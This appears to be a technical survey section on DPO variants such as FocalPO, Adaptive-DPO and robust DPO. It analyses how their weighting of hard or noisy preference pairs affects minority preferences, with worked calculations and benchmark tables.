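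Gao and colleagues do not report how many pairs from each group of raters remain after filtering, and they could not have, because GPT-4 was the rater. Testing this directly would require a dataset that records who gave each label. Researchers could then compute the validation loss as before and count the remaining pairs in each group.

### Evidence for keeping the hard pairs

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* challenges the practice of discarding hard pairs. Pang and colleagues call a pair hard if the AI ratings of its two answers are close. On such pairs, DPO can lower the probability of both answers, including the preferred one. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the easier pairs and then supervised fine-tuning on the hard ones, where the model learns to reproduce the preferred answer without comparing it to the other. With the default threshold, about 7,400 pairs in UltraFeedback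 count as hard.

On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 14.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 percent for DPO and 8.9 percent for Selective DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 16.6 percent, below DPO's 20.4. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depended heavily on which pairs were treated as hard. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, the win rate fell to 8.7 percent. When they raised the threshold so that about half of the pairs counted as hard, it fell to 3.8 percent, roughly the model's win rate before preference training.

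Their reruns also weaken the case for Selective DPO. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it still gave Llama-3-8B a much higher win rate than DPO did, 30.4 percent against 16.8, but the advantage vanished after correcting for length. On a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been through instruction training, Selective DPO's length-corrected win rate was 3.3 percent, against 19.5 percent for DPO. Unsuitable settings may partly explain such a poor result, but it shows that the original gains do not carry over automatically.

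Supervised fine-tuning could also help preserve minority preferences, though Pang and colleagues did not test this. If 70 people choose A and 30 choose B, the model is trained on 70 copies of A and 30 of B. If the answers are equally long, the model fits this data best by producing them in that ratio. With DPO at β = 0.01, the value used in these experiments, the model would almost never produce B.

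In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) train only on the hardest tenth of the data. They measure difficulty with a separate model already trained on preferences, and count a pair as harder when that model's margin for it is smaller. They argue that a small margin gives a pair a large weight in DPO, so the model being trained has more to learn from it.

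They tested reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The datasets included two with human labels, SHP and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| Skywork (AI labels) | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
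| SHP (human labels) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Anthropic (human labels) | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

Training on the hard pairs was consistently better than training on random ones, by 2 to 4 points, and nearly as good as training on the full dataset. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that hard pairs are mostly labeling errors. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so those that the separate model ranks wrongly come first, followed by the near ties. If most of the selected labels had been wrong, a reward model trained only on those pairs should have learned to prefer worse answers. Like Gao and colleagues, they do not break down their selection by rater group, even for the human data.

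In their comparison, Selective DPO did worse than training on the hardest tenth of the pairs on all four of the main datasets. This is not a fair test of the original method. They cut it to 10 percent of the data and describe it as selecting pairs by margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues kept half the data and selected pairs by validation loss.

Hard pairs also proved useful for models that answer questions about images. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, in which a model describes things that a picture does not show. They found that ordinary DPO fits the easy pairs too closely. Their method keeps every pair but multiplies its margin by a factor between 1 and 2, which is highest for the easiest pairs, so the loss on those pairs flattens out sooner. With a factor of 2, a pair at first influences the model twice as much as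 it would with a factor of 1, but it has less influence once the margin passes about 0.9.

On the AMBER benchmark, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 35.7 percent with DPO to 28.0 percent with DA-DPO. Removing the easiest 10, 25 or 50 percent of the pairs outright did not steadily improve results, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the loss of variety in the data. They also sorted the dataset by difficulty and trained a separate model on each quarter. Training on the hardest quarter did not reduce hallucinations the most, which they attribute to noisy pairs, such as those in which the "rejected" answer is correct.

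### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "hard", which refers to different pairs in each of these studies.

| Study | What makes a pair hard | What happens to hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on other pairs from the same dataset | Removed |
| Pang and colleagues | Two AI ratings that are close together | Kept, but with supervised fine-tuning |
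| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin under a separate, already trained model | Only these are kept |
| Qiu and colleagues | Small difference in the scores that two image-and-text models give the answers | Kept, with less emphasis on easy pairs |

The preferred answer is by definition the one with the higher rating, so a rating gap can never be negative, and Pang and colleagues' hard pairs are those the AI rater scored almost equally. Validation loss is highest where the scoring models confidently predict the opposite label, so a pair with ratings of 5 and 1 can have a higher loss than a near tie. Pang and colleagues found a clear correlation between the two measures, but Gao and colleagues found that the rating gaps of easy and difficult pairs overlapped too much to predict difficulty.

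The amount of data matters too. Gao and colleagues asked whether to add the harder half to the easier half, while Qi and colleagues asked which tenth to choose if you can use only a tenth. Hard pairs could be the best tenth to train on and still do harm when added to the easier half. The tasks also differ. Many of Qiu and colleagues' pairs contain a deliberately inserted error, so the preferred answer is usually correct by design and the model learns from the hard pairs to notice small mistakes, whereas pairs from open-ended conversation may not contain a mistake.

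Some studies support Gao and colleagues. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows, in theory and in experiments on three models, that reward models learn better from pairs with a large, consistent difference in reward. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) offers a more general reason for mixed results. In the simple network it studies, either easy-first or hard-first training can look better depending on the training settings, and an advantage for hard-first training was a sign that the settings were poorly chosen.

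None of the four definitions identifies the pairs that people disagree on. For example, two answers with equal ratings from GPT-4 may divide human raters or leave them all indifferent. Filters based on agreement between raters come closer, but they require several human labels for each pair.

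## FocalPO: giving less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly

FocalPO keeps every pair, unlike Selective DPO, which drops hard pairs before the final training run. It changes the loss so that a pair with a strongly negative margin has less influence on the model. Liu and colleagues designed it in response to a finding that DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking, even though it gives wrongly ranked pairs the most weight.

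### Rankings that DPO does not correct

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured models' ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60 percent on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42 percent on a set of pairs with several human votes each, or 54 percent after a correction for answer length. A model that optimized the DPO loss perfectly would have ranked about 99 percent of the same pairs correctly, with β at the middle of the range considered.

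They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 of the training pairs during training. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the models had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the margins of correctly ranked pairs had grown.

The reference model explains this. Let c be the log probability it gives the rejected answer minus the log probability it gives the preferred one. DPO measures change from the reference model, so the trained model ranks the two answers correctly only when the margin reaches βc. If c is 100 and β is 0.1, the margin has to reach +10, but at +5 the pair's weight in DPO is already below 0.01, so the pair has little further effect on training. A smaller β lowers the required margin, but the log probabilities still have to move just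 as far. A later theoretical paper, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), also concludes that DPO can have a low loss on such a pair while the model still prefers the rejected answer.

Uncorrected rankings are not necessarily a defect. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Among the individual pairs they examined, the hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones usually had a preferred answer that was plainly better. This suggests that close or contested choices are more common among the hard pairs, but the evidence is a few examples from one dataset.

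Liu and colleagues take the finding as a reason to give less weight to wrongly ranked pairs. However, the two papers define "wrongly ranked" differently. Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two answers, whereas FocalPO uses the DPO margin, which is zero for every pair when training begins. In the example with c = 100, a pair with a margin of +5 is still wrongly ranked by Chen and colleagues' definition but correctly ranked by FocalPO's. Most of the pairs that DPO failed to correct were of this kind, since their margins rose during training but not enough to correct the ranking. FocalPO barely changes the weight of such pairs. It mainly affects pairs whose margins became negative because the rest of the data pushed the model away from their labels, and these can include both mistakes and minority preferences.

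A negative margin can also come from how often each pair of answers is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model that has only one adjustable number. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO gave the best answer the lowest probability, 21 percent. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave it the highest, 48 percent. In the first case, the model's ranking contradicted the labels that favoured the best answer because those labels were few and the model was too simple to fit all the comparisons.

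### Focal loss and its reversal

FocalPO adapts a loss from object detection. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked on detectors that check about 100,000 places in a photograph, nearly all of which show only background. Each background patch is easy and has a small loss, but together they can overwhelm the few patches that contain an object. Focal loss therefore shrinks the loss of easy examples:

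focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and γ sets how strongly the loss favours hard examples. With γ = 2, which worked best for Lin and colleagues, the loss is a hundredth of its usual value at p = 0.9 and a quarter at p = 0.5. For a badly misclassified example, it is nearly unchanged. Lin and colleagues note that this is the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers.

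In FocalPO, p is σ(m), the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives the recorded preference. Liu and colleagues wanted to favour the easy pairs, so they first changed the exponent from γ to −γ. Training with that version often broke down numerically, and they replaced the factor with a simpler one:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ × log p, with γ = 0.05

FocalPO describes p^γ as an approximation of (1 − p)^(−γ), but the two factors treat badly misranked pairs differently. With (1 − p)^(−γ), a pair with a margin of −10 keeps essentially its full DPO weight, and correctly ranked pairs gain some. With p^γ, the badly misranked pair loses most of its weight.

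Focal loss keeps a common class from dominating training at the expense of a rare one, which makes sense when the rare labels are trustworthy. Liu and colleagues reverse the weighting, so labels that contradict the model's ranking count for less. On a contested question, those labels come mostly from the minority, so the reversal favors the majority.

### How much weight each pair keeps

To find the weight, differentiate the loss with respect to the margin. The slope of p is p(1 − p), and the slope of log p is 1 − p. The product rule then gives a slope of

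−[γ × p^γ × (1 − p) × log p + p^γ × (1 − p)]

so the weight of a pair is

(1 − p) × p^γ × (1 + γ log p)

The factor 1 − p is the DPO weight, σ(−m). The other two factors are close to 1 when the model's ranking matches the label and shrink as p approaches zero. The table shows the result for γ = 0.05.

| Margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight | Share of DPO weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 99% |
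| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 93% |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 80% |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 58% |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% |
| −20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues write that FocalPO gives the highest weights to pairs with margins close to zero, but the weight in their formula peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where the model gives the recorded preference a probability of roughly 10 percent. A wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −2 still counts six times as much as a correctly ranked pair at +2, compared with about seven times in DPO. A wrongly ranked pair counts less than a pair at +2 only if its margin is below −15.

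When the margin falls below −20, the weight becomes negative, and training pushes the model towards the answer that the rater rejected. This is unlikely to matter at the published settings. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with β = 0.01, where a margin of −20 requires the two log ratios to differ by 2,000.

### The 70 to 30 pair under the new loss

The earlier pair, on which 70 percent of people prefer A and 30 percent prefer B, shows how the change affects a minority. The figures below are calculated for one pair with many honest labels and are not experimental results.

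With the ordinary log loss, the two groups balance at an estimate of 0.70, where each B label has a weight of 0.7 and each A label a weight of 0.3. FocalPO with γ = 0.05 reduces these weights to about 0.62 and 0.29. The A labels now have a total weight of 0.7 × 0.29, or 0.203, against 0.3 × 0.62, or 0.186, for the B labels. The estimate rises until the totals are equal again, at about 0.72.

The last column of the table shows each estimate as the odds that the model answers A, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to give either answer.

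| γ | Estimated preference for A | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.70 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.05 (FocalPO) | 0.72 | 12,500 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 45,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 5 million to 1 |
| 0.5 | rises towards 1 | no limit |

The effect is small at the published setting, much smaller than that of a majority vote among three raters, which raised the estimate to 0.78. At γ = 0.2, it is about as large as the effect of deleting half of the B labels. The model underestimates smaller minorities by a larger proportion. At γ = 0.05, it estimates a 5 percent minority at 3.6 percent and a 1 percent minority at about 0.6 percent.

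The balance point disappears somewhere near γ = 0.25. The penalty for a single label, −p^γ log p, grows as p falls until log p = −1/γ, then shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.5, the maximum is at p = 0.135. Once the model gives B a probability below 13.5 percent, each further B label pushes that probability lower, because the loss on the label now falls as the probability falls. A model that starts at 50 percent, as in DPO, ends up certain of A. It would become certain of B only if its starting probability for A were below about 20 percent.

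Even with γ = 0.05, complete certainty has a lower average loss than the estimate of 0.72. But to reach certainty, the model would have to pass through a region of very high loss, where it gives B a probability of about two in a billion, so training should stop at the nearer low point.

A loss is called a strictly proper scoring rule if its average is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Log loss has this property, but Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that the original focal loss lacks it for any γ above zero. Their proof is for the factor (1 − p)^γ, but the balance of forces described above shows that FocalPO lacks the property too.

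The two losses err in opposite directions. The original focal loss with γ = 2 would estimate the 70 to 30 split at about 58 to 42, which overstates the minority's share. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also proved that the model that minimizes this loss always identifies the most likely class, which is enough for a detector that only has to name an object. In preference training, the size of the estimate matters too, because a small β turns a slight overestimate into a large change in behaviour.

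Liu and colleagues argue that FocalPO makes the preference probabilities smoother and curbs overconfidence in wrong rankings. They prove that its loss is never higher than a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the entropy of the predicted preference. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is, so lowering that sum favors more certain predictions. The bound does not determine where the loss's minimum lies, but it gives no reason to expect a more even estimate on a contested pair.

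Real datasets complicate the calculation because a network cannot set each pair's margin independently. An experiment could train models with different values of γ on pairs that each have several human votes, then compare each predicted preference with how the votes split.

### Win rates and their limits

Liu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and a Mistral-7B model. They compared FocalPO with DPO and several of its variants, including SimPO, which drops the reference model, corrects for length and requires a fixed margin. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

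| Method | Llama-3-8B, corrected for length | Llama-3-8B, uncorrected | Mistral-7B, corrected for length | Mistral-7B, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 23.9% | 20.4% |

FocalPO's lead of 6.5 points over DPO on Llama is substantial. Its one-point lead over SimPO is smaller than the sampling error, which is almost two points for a win rate near 50 percent on 805 instructions. On Mistral, FocalPO's 3.3-point lead over DPO is smaller than the differences between research groups. Gao and colleagues reported a length-corrected win rate of 15.1 percent for DPO on a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback, 5.5 points below the DPO result here.

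The large effect is also surprising because FocalPO changes the loss only mildly. Between margins of −1 and +1, it keeps 87 to 97 percent of each pair's DPO weight. Part of the gain on Llama may come from tuning, since Liu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method and reported the best result.

Results on other tests were mixed. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions. FocalPO scored 8.1 and DPO 8.0 with Llama, and both scored 7.4 with Mistral. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose by 3.4 points with Llama and 1.9 with Mistral. The share of correct GSM8K answers fell from 75.4 to 72.6 percent with Llama but rose from 31.8 to 33.0 percent with Mistral.

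Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to wrongly ranked pairs with the original focal factor (γ = 1). This did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better. But FocalPO lowers the ratio of the weight at −2 to the weight at +2 only from seven to six, while the focal factor raises it to 36. A large shift towards wrongly ranked pairs therefore made results worse, but a shift as small as FocalPO's might not have.

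None of these results bears directly on minority preferences. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM supplied the training labels, and GPT-4 models judged the answers. Liu and colleagues do not report how well the trained models predict a split among human raters, or whether they still produce less popular answers when sampled many times.

### Later methods

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicFocalPO*, argue that a fixed factor is a poor choice because a model can learn harder pairs as training goes on. Their method first concentrates on correctly ranked pairs, then gradually brings in harder ones. They report better results than DPO and FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with the same two base models. The schedule could matter for minorities because, if the factor returns to 1 before training ends, the balance point for the 70 to 30 pair returns to 0.70, and the model can reach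 it if enough training remains.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, make the opposite diagnosis. In their view, DPO puts too much effort into pairs that the model already ranks correctly and too little into those it ranks wrongly. They build on SimPO and measure each pair by r, the difference between the length-corrected log probabilities of the two answers, multiplied by β. The loss is −log σ(r − t), where t is a target that the method sets separately for each pair:

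t = max(μ × (μ − r) / s, 0)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of r in the current batch of training pairs. Suppose both are 1. A pair with r = −1 then has a target of 2, which raises its weight from 0.73 to 0.95. A pair with r = 1 has a target of 0, and its weight stays at 0.27. A further scaling step strengthens the effect on the hardest pairs.

Deng and colleagues report that AMaPO improves ranking accuracy and performance on instruction-following and reasoning. This need not contradict FocalPO's results, because AMaPO's measure doesn't use a reference model. If the model already misranked a pair before preference training, AMaPO gives that pair a large push, whereas FocalPO treats it as neutral at the start. On contested pairs, giving extra weight to the labels that the model ranks wrongly would tend to pull the estimate back towards an even split. It would do the same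 for mistaken labels.

Researchers can also let a network learn the weights. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a small network that sets each pair's weight from the difference and the sum of the scores the model implicitly gives the two answers. The sum adds information about the overall quality of the answers but not about the rater, so it cannot distinguish a careless click from a sincere minority choice.

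## Adaptive-DPO: treating minority preferences as errors in image generation

AI models supplied the labels for Selective DPO and FocalPO, so neither experiment could show what happens to people in a minority. Adaptive-DPO learns from people's own choices between images and is meant to suppress unusual tastes, among other things. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *When Preferences Diverge* that it "identifies and suppresses problematic minority samples while preserving legitimate majority preferences".

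The method is for diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It builds on Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO that replaces the log probabilities with the model's error in predicting the noise added to a picture. A pair's margin rises when training reduces this error more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

### Errors and tastes under one name

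The training data come from a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built for people who enjoy generating images (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). A user types a prompt, sees two pictures and picks one or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained on the second version of the dataset, which has about 959,000 pairs.

They call a label a minority sample if it departs from the consensus, whether by mistake or because of what they describe as "valid but niche preferences". Their example of a mistake is a pair for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water", where the user chose the picture they consider clearly worse. Their example of a niche taste is a pair for "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". They showed it to 25 people of different ages and genders, of whom 18 preferred the picture on the left and 7 preferred the one on the right, which the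 original user had also chosen. This 72 to 28 split is close to the 70 to 30 pair in the earlier calculations. Adaptive-DPO is designed to reduce the influence of both labels on training.

The user may also have had a reason that the 25 people could not know. Pick-a-Pic users judge pictures for prompts they wrote, and Kirstain and colleagues stress that outsiders don't know the user's context or idea. When the researchers' own friends and colleagues judged pairs from the dataset, they scored 68.0 percent at matching the user's choice, while random guessing scored 56.8 percent (a tie could earn half a point).

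### How the method scores a pair

Let ℓ be a pair's margin before multiplication by β. The method calculates ℓ with several versions of the model, namely the current one and running averages of its earlier weights. It then combines two numbers:

c = 1 − average of σ(15ℓ)

s = variance of ℓ across the versions

u = s × c

The value of c is close to 1 when the model's predictions contradict the label. Zhang and colleagues expect this when the label is a mistake, because a network first learns the patterns that most labels share. The value of s is high when the prediction fluctuates, which they expect when the criteria behind a choice are complicated. They call c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but both describe the model and use no information about the raters.

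The score u then sets the pair's weight W and a target Γ for its margin:

loss = −W × log σ(βℓ − Γ), with W = 1 / (1 + k·u) and Γ = k₂u² + c₂

The constant k is 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 for the larger SDXL. Because k₂ is negative, pairs with a low score get a higher target and influence the model for longer. The target matters little in practice. Without it, the main result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 0.43 to 0.41.

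The table shows the weights for four invented pairs, with three versions of the model and k = 10.

| Prediction compared with the label | ℓ in three versions | c | s | u | Weight W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more and more | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Wavers | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Contradicts more and more | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
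| Contradicts steadily | −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The score is the product of c and s, so it is small whenever either is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues write that a large score means that either c or s is large, but a label that the model steadily contradicts has a small score and keeps its full weight. The labels that lose the most weight are those the model is still moving away from, and these could be mistakes or minority preferences.

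### Results with flipped and real labels

To show that minority samples do harm, Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the altered data. The table gives scores on the Pick-a-Pic validation prompts from ImageReward, a model that rates images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.15 before preference training. Robust DPO is a loss that corrects for a known rate of random flips.

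| Labels flipped | Diffusion-DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Flipping 20 percent of the labels erased about half of Diffusion-DPO's gains. This is good evidence that random mistakes do harm, but it is little evidence about minority tastes. A random flip doesn't express anyone's preference, so no preference is lost when a model resists it. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their flips are spread evenly, whereas real minority labels may depend on how difficult a choice is or how good the pictures are.

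On the real data, with no labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO leads Diffusion-DPO by 0.27. The lead is 0.36 with 30 percent of the labels flipped, so most of it exists before anyone adds noise. Mistakes already in Pick-a-Pic could explain this, but so could other effects of changing the loss. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred pictures reached 0.31, though it does nothing about minority labels. The formula for the weight also matters a great deal, since three other formulas using the same score u gave results between 0.07 and 0.37. On SDXL the gain was smaller, with 0.95 for Adaptive-DPO, 0.93 for Robust DPO and 0.87 for Diffusion-DPO.

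### Metrics that measure average taste

Zhang and colleagues measured success with ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and an aesthetic score. None of these models takes account of who is viewing the image. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on Pick-a-Pic itself, with a single score for all users. They also tested how well each model predicts users' choices, a test on which guessing again scores 56.8 percent. PickScore reached 70.5 percent, HPS 66.7, ImageReward 61.1 and the aesthetic score 56.8. Adaptive-DPO's gains therefore look most impressive on a model that is only slightly better than guessing at predicting what these users like.

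In another test, Zhang and colleagues relabeled every pair by majority vote, counting the user's label and the same four metrics, so the user's label was reversed whenever at least three metrics disagreed with it. Training Diffusion-DPO on these labels raised its ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32. This rise is unsurprising because the metrics used to score the model also helped determine its training labels.

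Pick-a-Pic records an anonymous ID for each user, and other researchers have used the dataset to study individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the choices of 631 users from 50 visual dimensions. Giving each user their own weights for these dimensions made the predictions 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than using the same weights for everyone. Independent mistakes cannot be predicted from a user's other choices, so some of the disagreement in Pick-a-Pic must be stable taste. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the app keeps the winning picture on screen for the next comparison, so the same picture could appear in both the training and the test pairs. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) also predicts choices from a user's history, and finds users who have similar tastes.

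Bai and colleagues then generated pictures to suit each user. An AI judge with a profile of the user's taste preferred these to the standard pictures in 63.0 percent of comparisons. The general metrics showed almost none of this gain. The personalized pictures won 47.6 percent of comparisons on PickScore, 52.0 percent on HPS and 45.4 percent on the aesthetic score. If these metrics miss a gain in personal fit, they could miss a loss too, so Adaptive-DPO's scores cannot show whether people with unusual tastes like its pictures less.

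### Why single labels cannot separate slips from a split

Even with better metrics, we could not tell minority preferences from labeling errors if each label came from a different, anonymous person. Suppose 80 percent of the labels for a pair favor A. A fifth of people may prefer B, or everyone may prefer A and a fifth of the labels may be mistakes. Both cases produce the same data, however many labels there are.

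*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this. Anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference, but not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people had no preference. If two situations produce the same labels, any test based only on those labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A weighting formula can't tell the two apart without an added assumption, such as that the dissenting labels are mistakes.

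Other kinds of data can separate the cases. In each row of this table, 80 percent of the labels favor A.

| What lies behind the labels | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with their earlier label | Ties, if raters may call them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B, no slips | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A, 20% of labels are slips | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 90% prefer A, 10% prefer B, 12.5% of labels are slips | 32% | 22% | 0% |
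| 60% prefer A, 40% see no difference and guess | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Asking the same person twice fully distinguishes the first two rows. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater's repeated answers disagree depends only on stable differences between raters. The gap is τ/2, where τ is the variance of raters' average answers, counting A as +1 and B as −1. In the first row, τ is 0.64 and the gap is 32 points. The last two rows have similar gaps, 10 and 12 points, but very different numbers of ties, so developers need to both repeat questions and allow ties.

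Knowing who gave each label also helps distinguish minority preferences from errors, even if nobody answers the same question twice. Suppose each rater judges five similar pairs of a realistic picture and a painted one. If a fifth of people prefer paintings, about one rater in five will choose the painting every time. If everyone prefers realism and a fifth of the labels are random mistakes, only about one rater in 3,000 will choose the painting every time. Raters who often contradict themselves on easy pairs are probably careless. Zhang and colleagues could have used the user IDs to check whether the labels they weakened came from people with consistent tastes, but they report no such check.

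This extra information cannot distinguish a rater who always misreads the instructions from one with a stable preference, and a rater who remembers an earlier slip may repeat it. Saravanan and colleagues' formula also requires about 15,000 repeated labels to guarantee a correct diagnosis of a single pair with 95 percent confidence, when τ and the share of ties are each 0.1 away from the chosen thresholds. Such guarantees are conservative, and the researchers' simulations worked with far fewer labels, but developers would still have to pool many similar pairs.

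### Losses designed for label noise

Adaptive-DPO belongs to a family of methods that try to make preference training resistant to wrong labels. The simplest assume that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. With L(m) = −log σ(m) as the ordinary DPO loss, two of them are:

conservative DPO: (1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

robust DPO: [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO treats each label as slightly uncertain, which stops the margin m from growing without limit. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) argue that this biases the result and derive robust DPO to remove the bias. If A is truly preferred to B, a share 1 − ε of the labels favors A and the remaining ε favors B. Averaging the robust loss over these labels cancels the L(−m) terms and leaves L(m), the loss that clean labels would give. The proof requires ε to be known, below one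 half and the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by testing several values.

The two corrections have opposite effects on the 70 to 30 pair, where no label is wrong. The odds are again for β = 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to give either answer.

| Assumed ε | Conservative DPO: estimate for A | Odds of A to B | Robust DPO: estimate for A | Odds of A to B |
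|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.70 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 760 to 1 | 0.75 | 59,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 130 to 1 | 0.83 | 9.8 million to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 25 to 1 | rises towards 1 | no limit |

Robust DPO effectively subtracts the expected number of mistakes from each side, which removes any minority no larger than ε. For the pair with 80 percent of its labels for A, setting ε to 0.2 raises the modeled probability that A is preferred to 100 percent. That is correct if the other labels are mistakes, but not if they reflect the real preferences of a fifth of the population.

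Dr. DPO, another method in this family, does not assume a flip rate. It gives each pair a single weight, which is lower when the pair's loss is high. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares it with ordinary DPO on data in which labels were flipped according to answer length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. When at least 20 percent of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO. The paper treats these flips as noise, but people who like short answers would produce similar labels.

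Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs with the largest margins, and the other model trains on that selection. They worry that a model filtering its own data would reinforce its own errors. A second model can catch errors peculiar to the first, but both learn from the same population, so both will tend to give small margins to the same minority preferences.

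More recent methods no longer assume a single flip rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the probability of a flip differs from pair to pair. *DeDPO* (2026), which also trains image models, is based on the observation that errors in labels from AI models are systematic rather than random. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual words or parts of words, because a rejected answer may contain sound passages. One of its two noise models makes flips more likely when two answers are close in quality. All of these methods still assume that noise has obscured a true preference.

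*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and reverses suspicious labels. The method treats each pair as a mixture of three cases: correct, flipped or tied. It compares the pair's margin with the recent average, and the further the margin falls below that average, the more strongly the method trains on the opposite label. A sincere minority label can therefore end up training the model toward the majority's preference. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5 percent of the labels, the method gave about 27 percent of its total weight to the "flipped" case. Some of the original labels were surely wrong too, but part of the excess probably arises because the method compares margins with an average, and many correctly labelled pairs must fall below it. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are training signals and do not show which labels are wrong.

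They also applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset with several human votes per pair. The average weight for "tied" was 0.081 on unanimous pairs and 0.090 on pairs where the raters disagreed, so the weight barely distinguished the two.

Counting disagreement as noise does not have to hurt minorities. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, list human subjectivity among the sources of noise, but use it as a reason for the model to be less certain. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from the share q of votes for an answer and trains against the worst case within a distance set by ρ. When the model favors that answer, it replaces q with

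q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.05, the estimate for A falls from 0.70 to 0.60, which favors the minority. The correction is largest for evenly divided pairs and zero for unanimous ones, so it needs several votes or a graded score for each pair. With one yes-or-no label per pair, as in most of Pick-a-Pic, DPO-PRO is the same as ordinary DPO.

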